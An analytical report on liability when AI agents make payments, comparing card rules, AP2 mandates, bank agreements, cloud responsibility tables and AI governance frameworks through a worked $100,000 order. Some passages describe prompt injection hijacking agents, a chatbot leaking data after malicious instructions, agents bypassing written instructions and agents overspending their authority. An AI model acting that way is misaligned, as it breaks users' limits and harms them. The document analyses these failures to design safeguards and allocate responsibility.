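Victims recovered 87% of the money in qualifying claims in the scheme's first three months, according to the regulator's revised figure. Over 18 months, they recovered 88%, or £316 million (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Reimbursement rose from 54% to 65% on Frontier Economics' broader measure, which includes scams outside the scheme. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, so there is little sign that refunds have made people careless, although rejections are only an indirect measure.

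The value of scams over Faster Payments also fell in the scheme's first year, to 21% below the 2023 average, a reduction of £73 million a year. Firms' other costs rose by between £44 million and £56 million, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But some scammers appear to have moved to payments the scheme doesn't cover. When Frontier counted the whole rise in international scams as a cost and added an estimate for scams that victims had not yet reported, the net result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

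Because the scheme started everywhere at once, Frontier had no unaffected firms for comparison. The biggest reductions were at firms that previously had the most fraud, which is at least where the incentive should have had the most effect.

### Wire transfers between businesses

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs wire transfers by American businesses. Suppose a hacker sends the retailer's bank a payment order in the retailer's name. The retailer bears the loss if it and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The retailer can avoid the loss only by proving that the hacker did not get in through its staff, its systems or any other source it controlled. If the bank skipped the procedure, it must refund the unauthorised payment.

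The bank must also have followed any written limit it had accepted on the customer's orders. This rule fits the cushion case more closely than the other payment rules do. If the retailer had agreed a $20,000 limit with its bank and paid by wire, the bank could not charge it $100,000 merely because the order passed the security procedure. The bank would have to show that the retailer had authorised the payment or was bound by it under agency law.

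A loss of 90,000 dollars or pounds would fall very differently under each rule:

| Rule | Cause of the loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-card shift | A thief uses a copied chip card in a shop | The merchant if it had no chip terminal, otherwise the issuer |
| 3-D Secure | A thief uses a stolen card number online | The issuer if the merchant ran or attempted the check, otherwise the merchant |
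| Regulation E | A thief uses a stolen debit card, and the consumer reports it within two business days | The consumer bears $50 and the bank $89,950 |
| UK reimbursement | A scammer tricks a consumer into paying | The consumer bears £5,000 and each firm £42,500, if the sending firm deducts nothing |
| Article 4A | A hacker breaks into a business's systems and sends a wire | The business if the bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure, otherwise the bank |

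### What agent chains lack

Visa admits banks instead of dealing with millions of merchants one by one. Each acquirer signs up merchants and covers their chargebacks if they can't pay, so it has good reason to turn away risky ones. Nobody has to cover what C owes if C can't pay, because a company can publish an agent card or run an MCP server without joining any organisation.

Card disputes also have to be cheap to decide. Visa processed 106 million of them in 2025, and the average in-store payment in the Kansas City data was about $40. Investigating who was careless would usually cost more than the payment. The chip and 3-D Secure rules avoid that investigation by relying on facts already in the payment record. Article 4A is more expensive to apply because a court may have to decide whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable, but wires are often large enough to justify the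 expense.

In the cushion chain, only A's mistake suits such a test, because someone could check a log to see whether A's software compared the total with $20,000 before paying. To establish B's mistake, someone would have to compare the instructions B received with the order it drafted, and A2A has no standard field for a condition such as "must be cancellable". C's mistake is even harder to fit into a liability shift, because there is no agreed safeguard that C could have failed to use.

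Rough rules are tolerable when losses are small and similar. A shop that unfairly loses a $40 dispute can stay in business, and such errors matter less over thousands of payments. The UK scheme's payments average about £1,050 per qualifying claim, and the cap protects firms from the rare huge claim. But a rule that put the whole $90,000 cushion loss on C could ruin C the first time it applied.

Networks can also punish members. Visa (2025) adds up the fraud reports and disputes on a merchant's online and other remote payments and divides the total by the number of payments. Since 1 April 2026, a US merchant with at least 1,500 such cases a month has counted as "excessive" if this ratio reaches 1.5%, down from 2.2%. The charge for exceeding the limit is $8 per disputed payment, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, and acquirers may pass this on to their merchants.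 A merchant with 100,000 payments and 1,600 disputes in a month could therefore face a bill of $12,800. Visa can also expel a bank that keeps breaking its rules.

No organisation has the power to decide which of A, B and C bears a loss. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts the protocols they use, but a vendor can adopt A2A or MCP without agreeing to let anyone decide who pays for a mistake. Visa and Mastercard are developing ways to identify agents that make payments, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes, but identifying the payer would not settle a dispute about B's draft or C's data.

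In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) doubts that the companies now writing standards for agents will fill this gap, because each would prefer another to bear the loss. The card networks had the same conflict of interest in 2015 and still moved counterfeit losses onto merchants. They could do so because merchants needed to accept cards, but A can leave any group whose rules it dislikes and keep calling B's agent.

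## Who bears the loss when an AI agent makes the payment?

In an example from Wagman, a family asks an AI agent to plan a holiday for no more than $5,000. The agent buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and picks a hotel that is a 40-minute journey from the sea. It also agrees to a revised deal, proposed by the airline's agent, that no longer includes checked bags. The family gave the agent permission to spend the money, and the airline and hotel supply exactly what the agent booked, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for.

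The card networks' grounds for a chargeback deal with thieves and with merchants who break their side of the bargain. The holiday went wrong earlier, between the family and its own agent. The same grounds do little better with the retailer's cushions:

| Ground for a dispute | The holiday | The $100,000 cushion order |
|---|---|---|
| Someone paid without permission | The family told the agent to book | A's agent had permission to buy, but only up to $20,000 |
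| The merchant charged the wrong amount | The charges match the bookings | The supplier charged the total on the order |
| The goods never arrived | The seats and the room are waiting | The supplier delivered 1,000 packs |
| The goods were faulty or not as described | The flights and hotel match their descriptions | The cushions are sound |

The retailer's best argument rests on the first ground, because A's agent, not the family's, overspent. But that ground is meant for fraud, and the retailer itself gave A's agent the means to pay. The lost right to cancel and the wrong pack size don't fit any of the four grounds.

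### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signature exposes any later change to the record.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or message hijacks an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code, not an AI model, to do all the checking.

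The first version of AP2 had a "Cart Mandate" for purchases the user approved on the spot and an "Intent Mandate" for purchases made in the user's absence. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces both with a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A separate Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor, to the card network if one is involved, and to the credential provider, which is the company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet. Either mandate can be "closed", so that it authorises one particular purchase, or "open", so that it sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

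When the user is present, a card purchase typically goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the goods and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs without an AI model.
3. The user reads the mandates there and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token, which stands in for the card details.
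5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches what it offered, and its processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A user who won't be present for the purchase signs open mandates beforehand, which set the conditions and name the agent's key. When the agent later finds something to buy, it signs the closed mandates with that key. The merchant checks the goods against the user's conditions, and the credential provider checks the payment. The standard checkout conditions are a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities. The standard payment conditions include a range for the amount, permitted recipients and cards, dates, and a total budget for repeat purchases.

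### The cushion order under AP2

AP2 would have stopped the $100,000 payment if the retailer had signed an open Payment Mandate with a maximum of $20,000. The credential provider's software would have compared the two amounts and refused to issue a token, whether or not A's agent had retained the limit.

The right to cancel is harder to protect because version 0.2 has no standard condition for it, although the first version mentioned refundability among the things an Intent Mandate might contain. A could still write its own condition into the mandate. The supplier's software must reject any condition it does not recognise, so the order would either fail or come back to the retailer for approval. The retailer has this protection only if A adds the condition.

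A mistake about pack size could pass every check. Suppose the retailer's mandate allowed 1,000 units of a product number that turned out to mean a pack of two cushions. The agent would buy 2,000 cushions for $20,000, exactly the limit. The quantity and the amount would both match the mandates, but the retailer would have $10,000 worth of cushions it didn't want.

AP2 also records very little of the delegation chain. The specification notes that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but leaves this outside its scope. The mandates would show what the retailer approved and what A's agent bought, but not what A's agent told B's or what number C's tool returned.

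### What a mandate can prove

In a dispute, an investigator can confirm that the mandates and receipts all refer to the same purchase, then use them to establish what the merchant offered, what the user approved, and whether the merchant and processor accepted it. A merchant could use these records against a customer who bought something and later called the payment fraudulent.

AP2's signed mandates can also help a user. The protocol's first version included a table of likely disputes, two of which involve an agent that picks the wrong item, such as blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the basket, the mandate shows that they approved blue shoes. If the agent bought the shoes on its own and broke the user's signed conditions, comparing the mandate with the purchase reveals the mismatch. The table was only a guide, because each payment network sets liability in its own contracts.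 AP2 has no rule about who pays, and version 0.2 also leaves dispute procedures and record-keeping periods to others.

One weakness of this evidence is that the agent drafts the mandate. If the agent misunderstands the request, the user may sign a document that contains the mistake. The agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, which gives the user a chance to catch the error. But a user who approves a long list of conditions on a phone without reading them has signed evidence that can be used against them if they later complain. As Wagman points out, a signature can't show that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives.

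It also matters whose key made the signature. AP2 allows an outside issuer to give the user a credential for signing mandates, but it also allows the agent's vendor to sign once the vendor's own trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. If the vendor signs, the proof that the retailer consented would come from A, the company the retailer wants to hold responsible.

### Visa, Mastercard and ChatGPT Wallet

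The card networks' schemes deal mainly with identity. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against the public keys of approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens in place of card numbers. Either scheme could confirm that the family's agent was genuine but could not detect that it had picked the wrong weekend.

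OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use it through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a face scan. This creates a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network then issues a token, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card details.

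A screen like that would have shown someone at the retailer the $100,000 figure. It might not have shown the lost right to cancel, which is not one of the three things the user reviews.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that users keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, and that merchants still handle returns. A refund for an item that was faultless but unwanted would therefore depend on the merchant's returns policy.

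| Scheme | What it can establish | Rule for an authorised purchase the user didn't want |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the user approved and what the merchant offered | None, left to the payment networks |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That an approved agent is dealing with the merchant | None of its own, so Visa's usual dispute rules apply |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | That a registered agent is paying | None of its own, so Mastercard's usual dispute rules apply |
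| ChatGPT Wallet | That the user approved these items at this total | No special rule, and OpenAI's general terms put responsibility on the customer |

Wagman, writing on 21 November, also found no rule that decides who pays when an agent stays within its spending authority but doesn't do what the user wanted.

The approval step in ChatGPT Wallet may be temporary. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman thinks the step shouldn't last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. Without the approval step, though, the record would show only a general instruction, which would leave more room to argue about what the user meant.

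### Banks shut agents out, then change their terms

Some agents log in to the user's bank account instead of using these schemes. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that three of the largest US banks moved to restrict this access in October 2026. JPMorgan Chase will keep outside agents off its systems until it has built its own tools to protect customers. Citi does not let them log in or make transactions, but customers can still give certain approved services read-only access to their account data. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises.

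The bans are hard to enforce. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected agents operating in customers' accounts, and that many got in because the customer shared a username and password.

In November several banks addressed these losses in their contracts. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, make millions of customers bear the cost of their agents' mistakes (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*). *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) lists PNC and Citizens as also making customers liable. Citi added clauses on outside agents.

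### Section 4 of Citi's agreement

Section 4 of Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), which covers wires and several other kinds of transfer, cautions customers against using any outside agent. A customer who uses one anyway is solely responsible for its instructions. Citi treats those instructions as authorised "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" the customer gave, and has no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority.

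So if the retailer banked with Citi and A's agent wired the $100,000, the $20,000 limit the retailer gave A would not bind the bank. A limit set with the bank itself could, because under section 3 the customer's permission for Citi to make transfers is subject to any applicable limit on the amount or the recipient.

Section 4 can't override the protection that Regulation E gives consumers against unauthorised transfers, but the regulation covers only some of the transfers in the agreement:

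| Transfer | Who can make it | Position under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic wire | Consumers and small businesses | Generally outside |
| International wire or Citibank Global Transfer from a consumer's account | Consumers | A separate set of rules on remittances applies |
| Intra Citi Transfer, to another customer's US account at Citi | Consumers | The rules on unauthorised transfers very probably apply |
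| Any transfer from a business account | Small businesses | Outside |

If a consumer tells an agent to send a friend $200 by Intra Citi Transfer and it sends $2,000, Section 4 puts the loss on the consumer. Regulation E probably does too, because the consumer gave the agent access to the account, like the woman who lent her nephew her debit card. If a court instead regards the agent as the consumer's own instrument, the consumer made the transfer, so it was never unauthorised.

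Once the consumer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, the agent's later transfers are unauthorised under Regulation E, and section 4 can't change that. When a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer, the bank must investigate, generally within ten business days, and has the burden of proving that the consumer authorised it. Citi still has these duties even if the customer agrees that it need not investigate.

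Who bears the loss is less clear when an attacker hijacks the agent. The consumer could argue that they gave access to the agent, not to the attacker. Citi could reply that the consumer gave the agent the password. Section 4 may not apply, since it covers an agent "acting on my behalf", and a hijacked agent is acting for someone else.

For domestic wires, the consumer must rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code instead. Its main protections against unauthorised payment orders are also hard to waive, but they are weak here because an agent that logs in with the customer's own password will normally pass the bank's security procedure. In section 6, the customer accepts that this procedure is commercially reasonable and is not meant to detect errors in an instruction. The customer would therefore usually bear the loss even without section 4. The remittance rules are more useful to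 a consumer who notices quickly, because they usually allow 30 minutes to cancel a transfer abroad, whoever made the mistake.

Section 4 thus changes the legal position less than its wording suggests. The most common error is an agent going beyond its instructions, and for that error section 4 mostly confirms who already bore the loss. Its greater effect may be to discourage customers from making claims they still have. In section 2, the customer accepts responsibility for transfers "to the fullest extent permitted by law", but section 4 does not mention that the law might limit it.

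### Reasons and reactions

The banks say their restrictions protect customers. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved. JPMorgan warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents."

Banks also have money at stake. An agent could move a household's idle cash from a checking account, where the average rate is 0.1%, to one that pays between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu cites an estimate from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. That gives banks a reason to block outside agents, however safe the agents are. The liability terms have a different explanation, since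 they make sense for any bank that can't see what a customer told an agent.

Customers have a reasonable case against those terms. A bank that can detect an outside agent can also block its payments or ask the customer to confirm them. If the bank recognises the agent and lets an unusual transfer go ahead, it has passed up an easy chance to prevent the loss. Under section 4, it has no financial reason to intervene. Lawyers expect the growing use of agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

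Regulators' reactions have been mixed. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that federal banking agencies had spent the year leaving AI agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move the opposite way. In October, regulators privately welcomed the banks' limits on agents' access, although officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. By December, regulators were looking at whether the banks' liability policies were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). A regulator can consistently approve of keeping agents out and object to making customers pay for losses caused by agents that get in.

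### Wagman's three proposals

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, wants mandates to record what a purchase is for as well as how much it may cost. They would include the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept and when the agent must stop and ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The merchant's agent, the payment provider and any later arbiter should each be able to check the relevant conditions without seeing the rest of the user's private instructions.

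That condition would have saved the family's airfare, and a similar one would have protected the cushion order. It suits AP2 because ordinary code can check whether a ticket is refundable. Code can also check that a hotel is within a kilometre of the beach, but not that it is "relaxing", so no mandate that software can enforce will cover everything users want.

More detailed mandates can also reveal how much a customer is willing to pay. The first version of AP2 described a shopper who wants a sold-out jacket in green and signs a mandate to pay up to 20% more for it. The merchant's agent reads the mandate and replies with a higher price. AP2's designers presented this as a benefit to both sides, but if the jacket normally sells for $100, a merchant that knows the customer will pay $120 has little reason to offer it at the normal price.

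Wagman's second proposal is to settle in advance who bears the loss. The candidates are the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent obtained better terms, the platform that ranked the options and the company that processed the payment. Wagman suggests asking which of them could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and notes that insurers can price a risk once it is clear who bears it. For A's overspending, the answer is easy, because comparing two numbers takes almost no effort. For the family's flights, the answer may depend on whether they named the weekend clearly. Someone would have to read the conversation, which is the kind of investigation that the chip-card rules avoid.

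The third proposal is a duty of loyalty. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but a platform that later earns fees or advertising money from merchants will have a conflict of interest that its users can't see. Brokers and financial advisers already have to disclose such conflicts and act in the client's best interest, and Wagman wants similar enforceable standards for consumers' agents. The same conflict could arise in the cushion chain. If the supplier paid B a 2% commission, B would earn $2,000 on the order the retailer got, instead of $200 on the one it wanted. The signatures in the chain could all be valid without revealing the commission.

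Wagman expects private standards to work well for identity and payment details, because every company gains when systems work together. He expects them to work less well for liability, because each company would rather someone else bear it. The terms that OpenAI and the banks published in November 2026 fit that prediction, since both put the loss on the customer, who had no part in writing them.

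## Can duties be divided by layer, as in cloud computing?

Cloud providers also write their own terms, but they publish tables that show customers in advance which security tasks are the customer's and which are the provider's. A business that rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft can look up who has to install updates and who guards the building. With a table like that for the cushion order, A, B and C would each have known before the task began which checks to make.

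### How the cloud split works

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides security duties between AWS and its customers. AWS secures the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides machines among customers, while customers secure what they put on top. AWS calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customers' part security "in" the cloud.

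The division of duties depends on the service. If the retailer keeps its customer list on a virtual machine rented through AWS's EC2 service, it must update the operating system, maintain its own programs and configure the machine's firewall. If it keeps the list in S3, AWS's storage service, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, but the retailer must still manage the data, its encryption options and the permissions to open it.

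Microsoft shows the same movement in a table that compares rented machines, platforms on which customers build their own applications, and finished software such as email:

| Security task | Rented machines | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Configurations and settings | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Identities and users | Customer | Customer | Customer |
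| Client devices | Customer | Customer | Shared |
| Applications | Customer | Shared | Shared |
| Network controls | Customer | Shared | Microsoft |
| Operating system | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Physical machines, network and data centre | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The provider decides how these duties are divided and can change the division. *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing*, a Microsoft white paper (Simorjay, 2017), assigned network controls on rented machines to both the provider and the customer. The current table assigns them to the customer alone. Simorjay also warned that many organisations wrongly assume most of their security duties pass to the provider when they move to the cloud. At that time, for example, a web service on Microsoft's Azure cloud was open to the public by default, and a customer who wanted it private had to change the setting.

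The tables divide up the work but don't determine who bears a loss. If AWS failed to fix a flaw in its infrastructure and a thief took the retailer's customer list, the tables would show that AWS had neglected its task. What the retailer could recover would depend on its contract with AWS, including any liability cap, and on the general law.

### Capital One's firewall

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, found a badly configured firewall on machines that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. Thompson used it to request temporary credentials from an AWS service that issues them to machines inside the network. The credentials gave access to the bank's storage, and Thompson copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

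Under AWS's split, Capital One was responsible for configuring the firewall and setting the permissions attached to the credentials. Amazon said the fault lay in the configuration, not in the underlying cloud.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. Amazon received no fine. Capital One's customers brought a class action against both companies, which denied liability, and Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle it.

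These payments match the division of duties but did not result from it. The regulator applied banking law, and the customers relied on tort and contract law.

The division of duties also obscured a question about the design of AWS's service. In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that rival clouds already protected their credential services against this kind of request. The following month AWS introduced a version that made the attack much harder, although customers had to choose to require it. Capital One's mistake let the intruder in, and the design of AWS's service made that mistake more damaging. A table that assigns each task to one company doesn't account for a failure that depends on both.

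### Salesloft Drift and its 700 customers

Drift, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, was an AI chat product for company websites. Many customers connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. For each connection, Drift held an access token, a digital key that lets one program access another without a password.

Between March and June 2025 an intruder got into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing code, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. In August the intruder used them to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.

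The companies described their own parts differently:

- Salesforce said that the problem came from the app's connection, not from a weakness in its core platform. It cut the connection off.
- Salesloft published investigators' findings that the intruder had come through its own systems, and told customers who managed their own Drift keys to replace them.
- Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose support records the intruder copied, told its own customers that it was responsible for the tools it chose, and apologised.

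All three descriptions can be true. Salesforce's platform worked as designed, Salesloft lost the credentials, and Cloudflare had decided to connect Drift to its records. But a table that divides tasks between Salesforce and its customer leaves out Drift, which had access to both. The companies also did not say in their accounts who would pay for the clean-up.

The cushion order is structured the same way. The retailer's dealings with A can be perfectly clear and still not cover anything B or C does.

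### What cloud providers have written for AI

Microsoft has extended its cloud responsibility model to AI by dividing an application into three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model, the application layer turns the model into a service, and the usage layer covers how people use that service. Microsoft says security duties generally fall on whoever performs the task. For Copilot, its finished AI assistant, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including plugin governance. Customers who build on its Azure AI platform share responsibility for model design, tuning and integration.

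If A built its ordering agent on Azure AI, this model would divide duties between A and Microsoft, but not between A and B.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents by how freely they act, regardless of which company supplies them. At the lowest of its four levels, an agent can look up free times in a calendar but can't book a meeting. At the highest, it can find in meeting notes that people agreed to meet again and send the invitations without being asked. A's ordering agent belongs one level below the highest, because a person starts the task and the agent then acts without further approval. The matrix would help A decide how closely to monitor the agent.

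The most ambitious version is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. It divides duties into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

CoSAI illustrates the rule with a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker gives it malicious instructions. The model's developer must document how vulnerable the model is to such attacks. The cloud platform must keep each customer's systems separate. The application developer should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the data, and the company using it should have classified the data and prepared for incidents. An investigator can then ask which controls failed instead of who was to blame in general.

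Under CoSAI's scheme, the rule of one accountable party no longer applies when agents work together with little supervision, which is when A and B would most need it. The organisation using an agent is mainly accountable when a person starts each action. Accountability moves to the application developer when the agent carries out approved plans or works within set limits. At the two highest levels of autonomy, the developer and the company that provides the agent platform share it. CoSAI also marks coordination among several agents as a shared task.

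CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts, and advises companies to make sure that their agreements cover them.

### Advice from Singapore and the cyber agencies

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026. The law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The country's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), updated the framework on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

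IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) tells organisations to define the responsibilities of their own teams and of outside vendors, because companies usually assign responsibility within a fixed workflow and an agent can change the workflow as it goes. This reason applies directly to delegation chains. The May version distinguishes companies that provide platforms for building agents from those that build the finished systems. It also treats an agent from an outside vendor as an added risk, because the customer can see and control less of what it does.

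The cushion order could be one of IMDA's examples, in which an agent invents an inventory figure and later steps order far too much stock. For actions that are hard to undo, IMDA recommends checkpoints where a person must approve them. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA prefers to enforce approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" a written instruction.

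The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) groups its advice by stage and names the main audience for each. The design advice is mostly for developers, the development advice for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation advice for vendors and operators.

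Several recommendations concern handoffs:

- Companies should set strict boundaries and controls where one agent passes work to another.
- An agent should not delegate without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted the authority.
- Companies should confirm critical facts in an agent's output against more than one source.
- Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

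The guidance is less helpful for deciding which company is responsible. It addresses most of its advice on running agents to vendors and operators together, so A and the retailer could each read that advice as the other's job. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but don't say who should have it. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent make a final payment of $100,000 that nobody has reviewed.

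### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns some of these duties into law. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Their providers must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

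Under Article 25, a deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the caterer buys a general writing agent and uses it to rank applicants for kitchen jobs, it has changed the agent's purpose in this way and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

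The same article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, tool, service or component used in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. Many free and open-source tools are exempt. If A sold a hiring agent that relied on B's agent to check qualifications, A and B would need such an agreement.

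That requirement assumes that A knows its suppliers. If A's hiring agent picked Vendor D from a public agent card halfway through a task, nobody would have had a chance to sign anything. Srinivasan makes the related criticism that when an agent calls another provider's tool during a task, responsibility spreads across several companies, none of which can see the whole chain of decisions.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act's logging rules for high-risk systems follow the same timetable. Even then, the duties won't apply to the cushion order, because buying stock for a shop is not a high-risk use.

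### A duty table for the cushion order

No law or framework provides a table for an order like the retailer's. One can be built from the cyber agencies' recommendations and from what each company knew at the time:

| Duty | Who has it | What it meant here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the conditions | Retailer | Tell A the quantity, the $20,000 limit and the need for a right to cancel | Done |
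| Pass the conditions on | A, then B | A tells B, and B writes the right to cancel into the draft | A did, B didn't |
| Supply correct data | C | Return a pack size of ten | Not done |
| Verify data that matters | B | Compare C's pack size with the supplier's own listing | Not done |
| Check the result before paying | A | Compare the draft with the limit and the other conditions | Not done |

The duty to verify goes to B because B, unlike C, knew that the pack size would determine the size of an order. Following the agencies' advice to use more than one source would have required one extra check of the supplier's catalogue.

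A is responsible for the final check because its agent held the retailer's conditions and was about to take the irreversible step. AWS argues that a language model cannot reliably enforce limits on itself, so companies should put fixed controls outside the agent. A's control would block any payment over $20,000 and reject any draft without a right to cancel, so it would also have caught B's omission.

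A could also have caught C's error. The retailer expected to pay about $10 a cushion, but $100,000 for what looked like 1,000 cushions is $100 each. So two companies could have noticed the wrong pack size, and that seems to conflict with CoSAI's rule against overlapping accountability. The cyber agencies, however, recommend several overlapping safeguards so that no single failure is fatal. The two approaches are compatible if each check has one owner but more than one check can catch the same error. B would answer for not comparing the pack size with the catalogue, and A for not noticing the price.

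B failed in two duties and A and C in one each, but that doesn't make B responsible for half of the $90,000, because the duties differ in how burdensome they are and how much harm they could prevent.

### Where the cloud model strains

In cloud computing, an application needs an operating system, which needs a machine, which needs a building, and a different company can take charge at each layer. A delegation chain can instead connect companies within the same layer. A's ordering agent and B's sourcing agent are both applications, so CoSAI's layers would group them together. The layers could separate C from the other two, since C would count as a data provider, but they don't determine whether A or B should have protected the right to cancel.

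A cloud table also divides duties between only two parties, the provider and its customer, and the provider writes it. If A, B and C each published one, nothing would make the three fit together. C could make B responsible for checking C's data, B could make A responsible for reviewing the draft, and A could make its customer, the retailer, responsible for reviewing purchases, as OpenAI's terms already do for its own agents. Each table would be complete, but the checks would end up with the retailer, which never saw C's data or B's draft.

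Timing adds to the difficulty. A cloud customer can read the table before moving its data. But if A's agent finds Vendor D during a task, D may finish the work before anyone at A can read D's table.

Some failures also cannot be attributed to a single company. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, warns that harmful behaviour can arise across a network of agents even when each one looks harmless. It says poor visibility and cascading errors can make responsibility harder to establish, and suggests that mapping the systems involved could help.

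These problems are smaller among companies that already know one another, and most companies whose agents exchange work in 2026 seem to. A, B and C could agree on one duty table and attach it to both contracts. They would have to base the table on their own tasks, though, because they couldn't derive it from a standard set of layers.

### A duty at each handoff

A different approach attaches duties to the handoff. Whoever passes work on must include the conditions that came with it. Whoever receives it must keep those conditions, or stop and say that it can't. Whoever takes a step that can't be undone must first check it against the original instructions.

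These rules work for two companies or twenty, and they don't depend on layers. They apply to Vendor D as soon as D accepts the task, even if A's staff have never heard of D. The GDPR already does something similar for personal data by making each company pass its duties down to the next. The rules can require little of a small supplier. C might only have to return the correct figure with its unit, so that "ten" clearly means ten cushions to a pack.

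There are two practical obstacles. Without a standard field for conditions in A2A, D's agent could overlook a condition written in a paragraph of text. Also, a rule about handoffs binds D only if a law imposes it or D has agreed to it. A could solve the second problem by programming its agent to refuse any partner that hasn't accepted the rules, but it would then have fewer partners to choose from.

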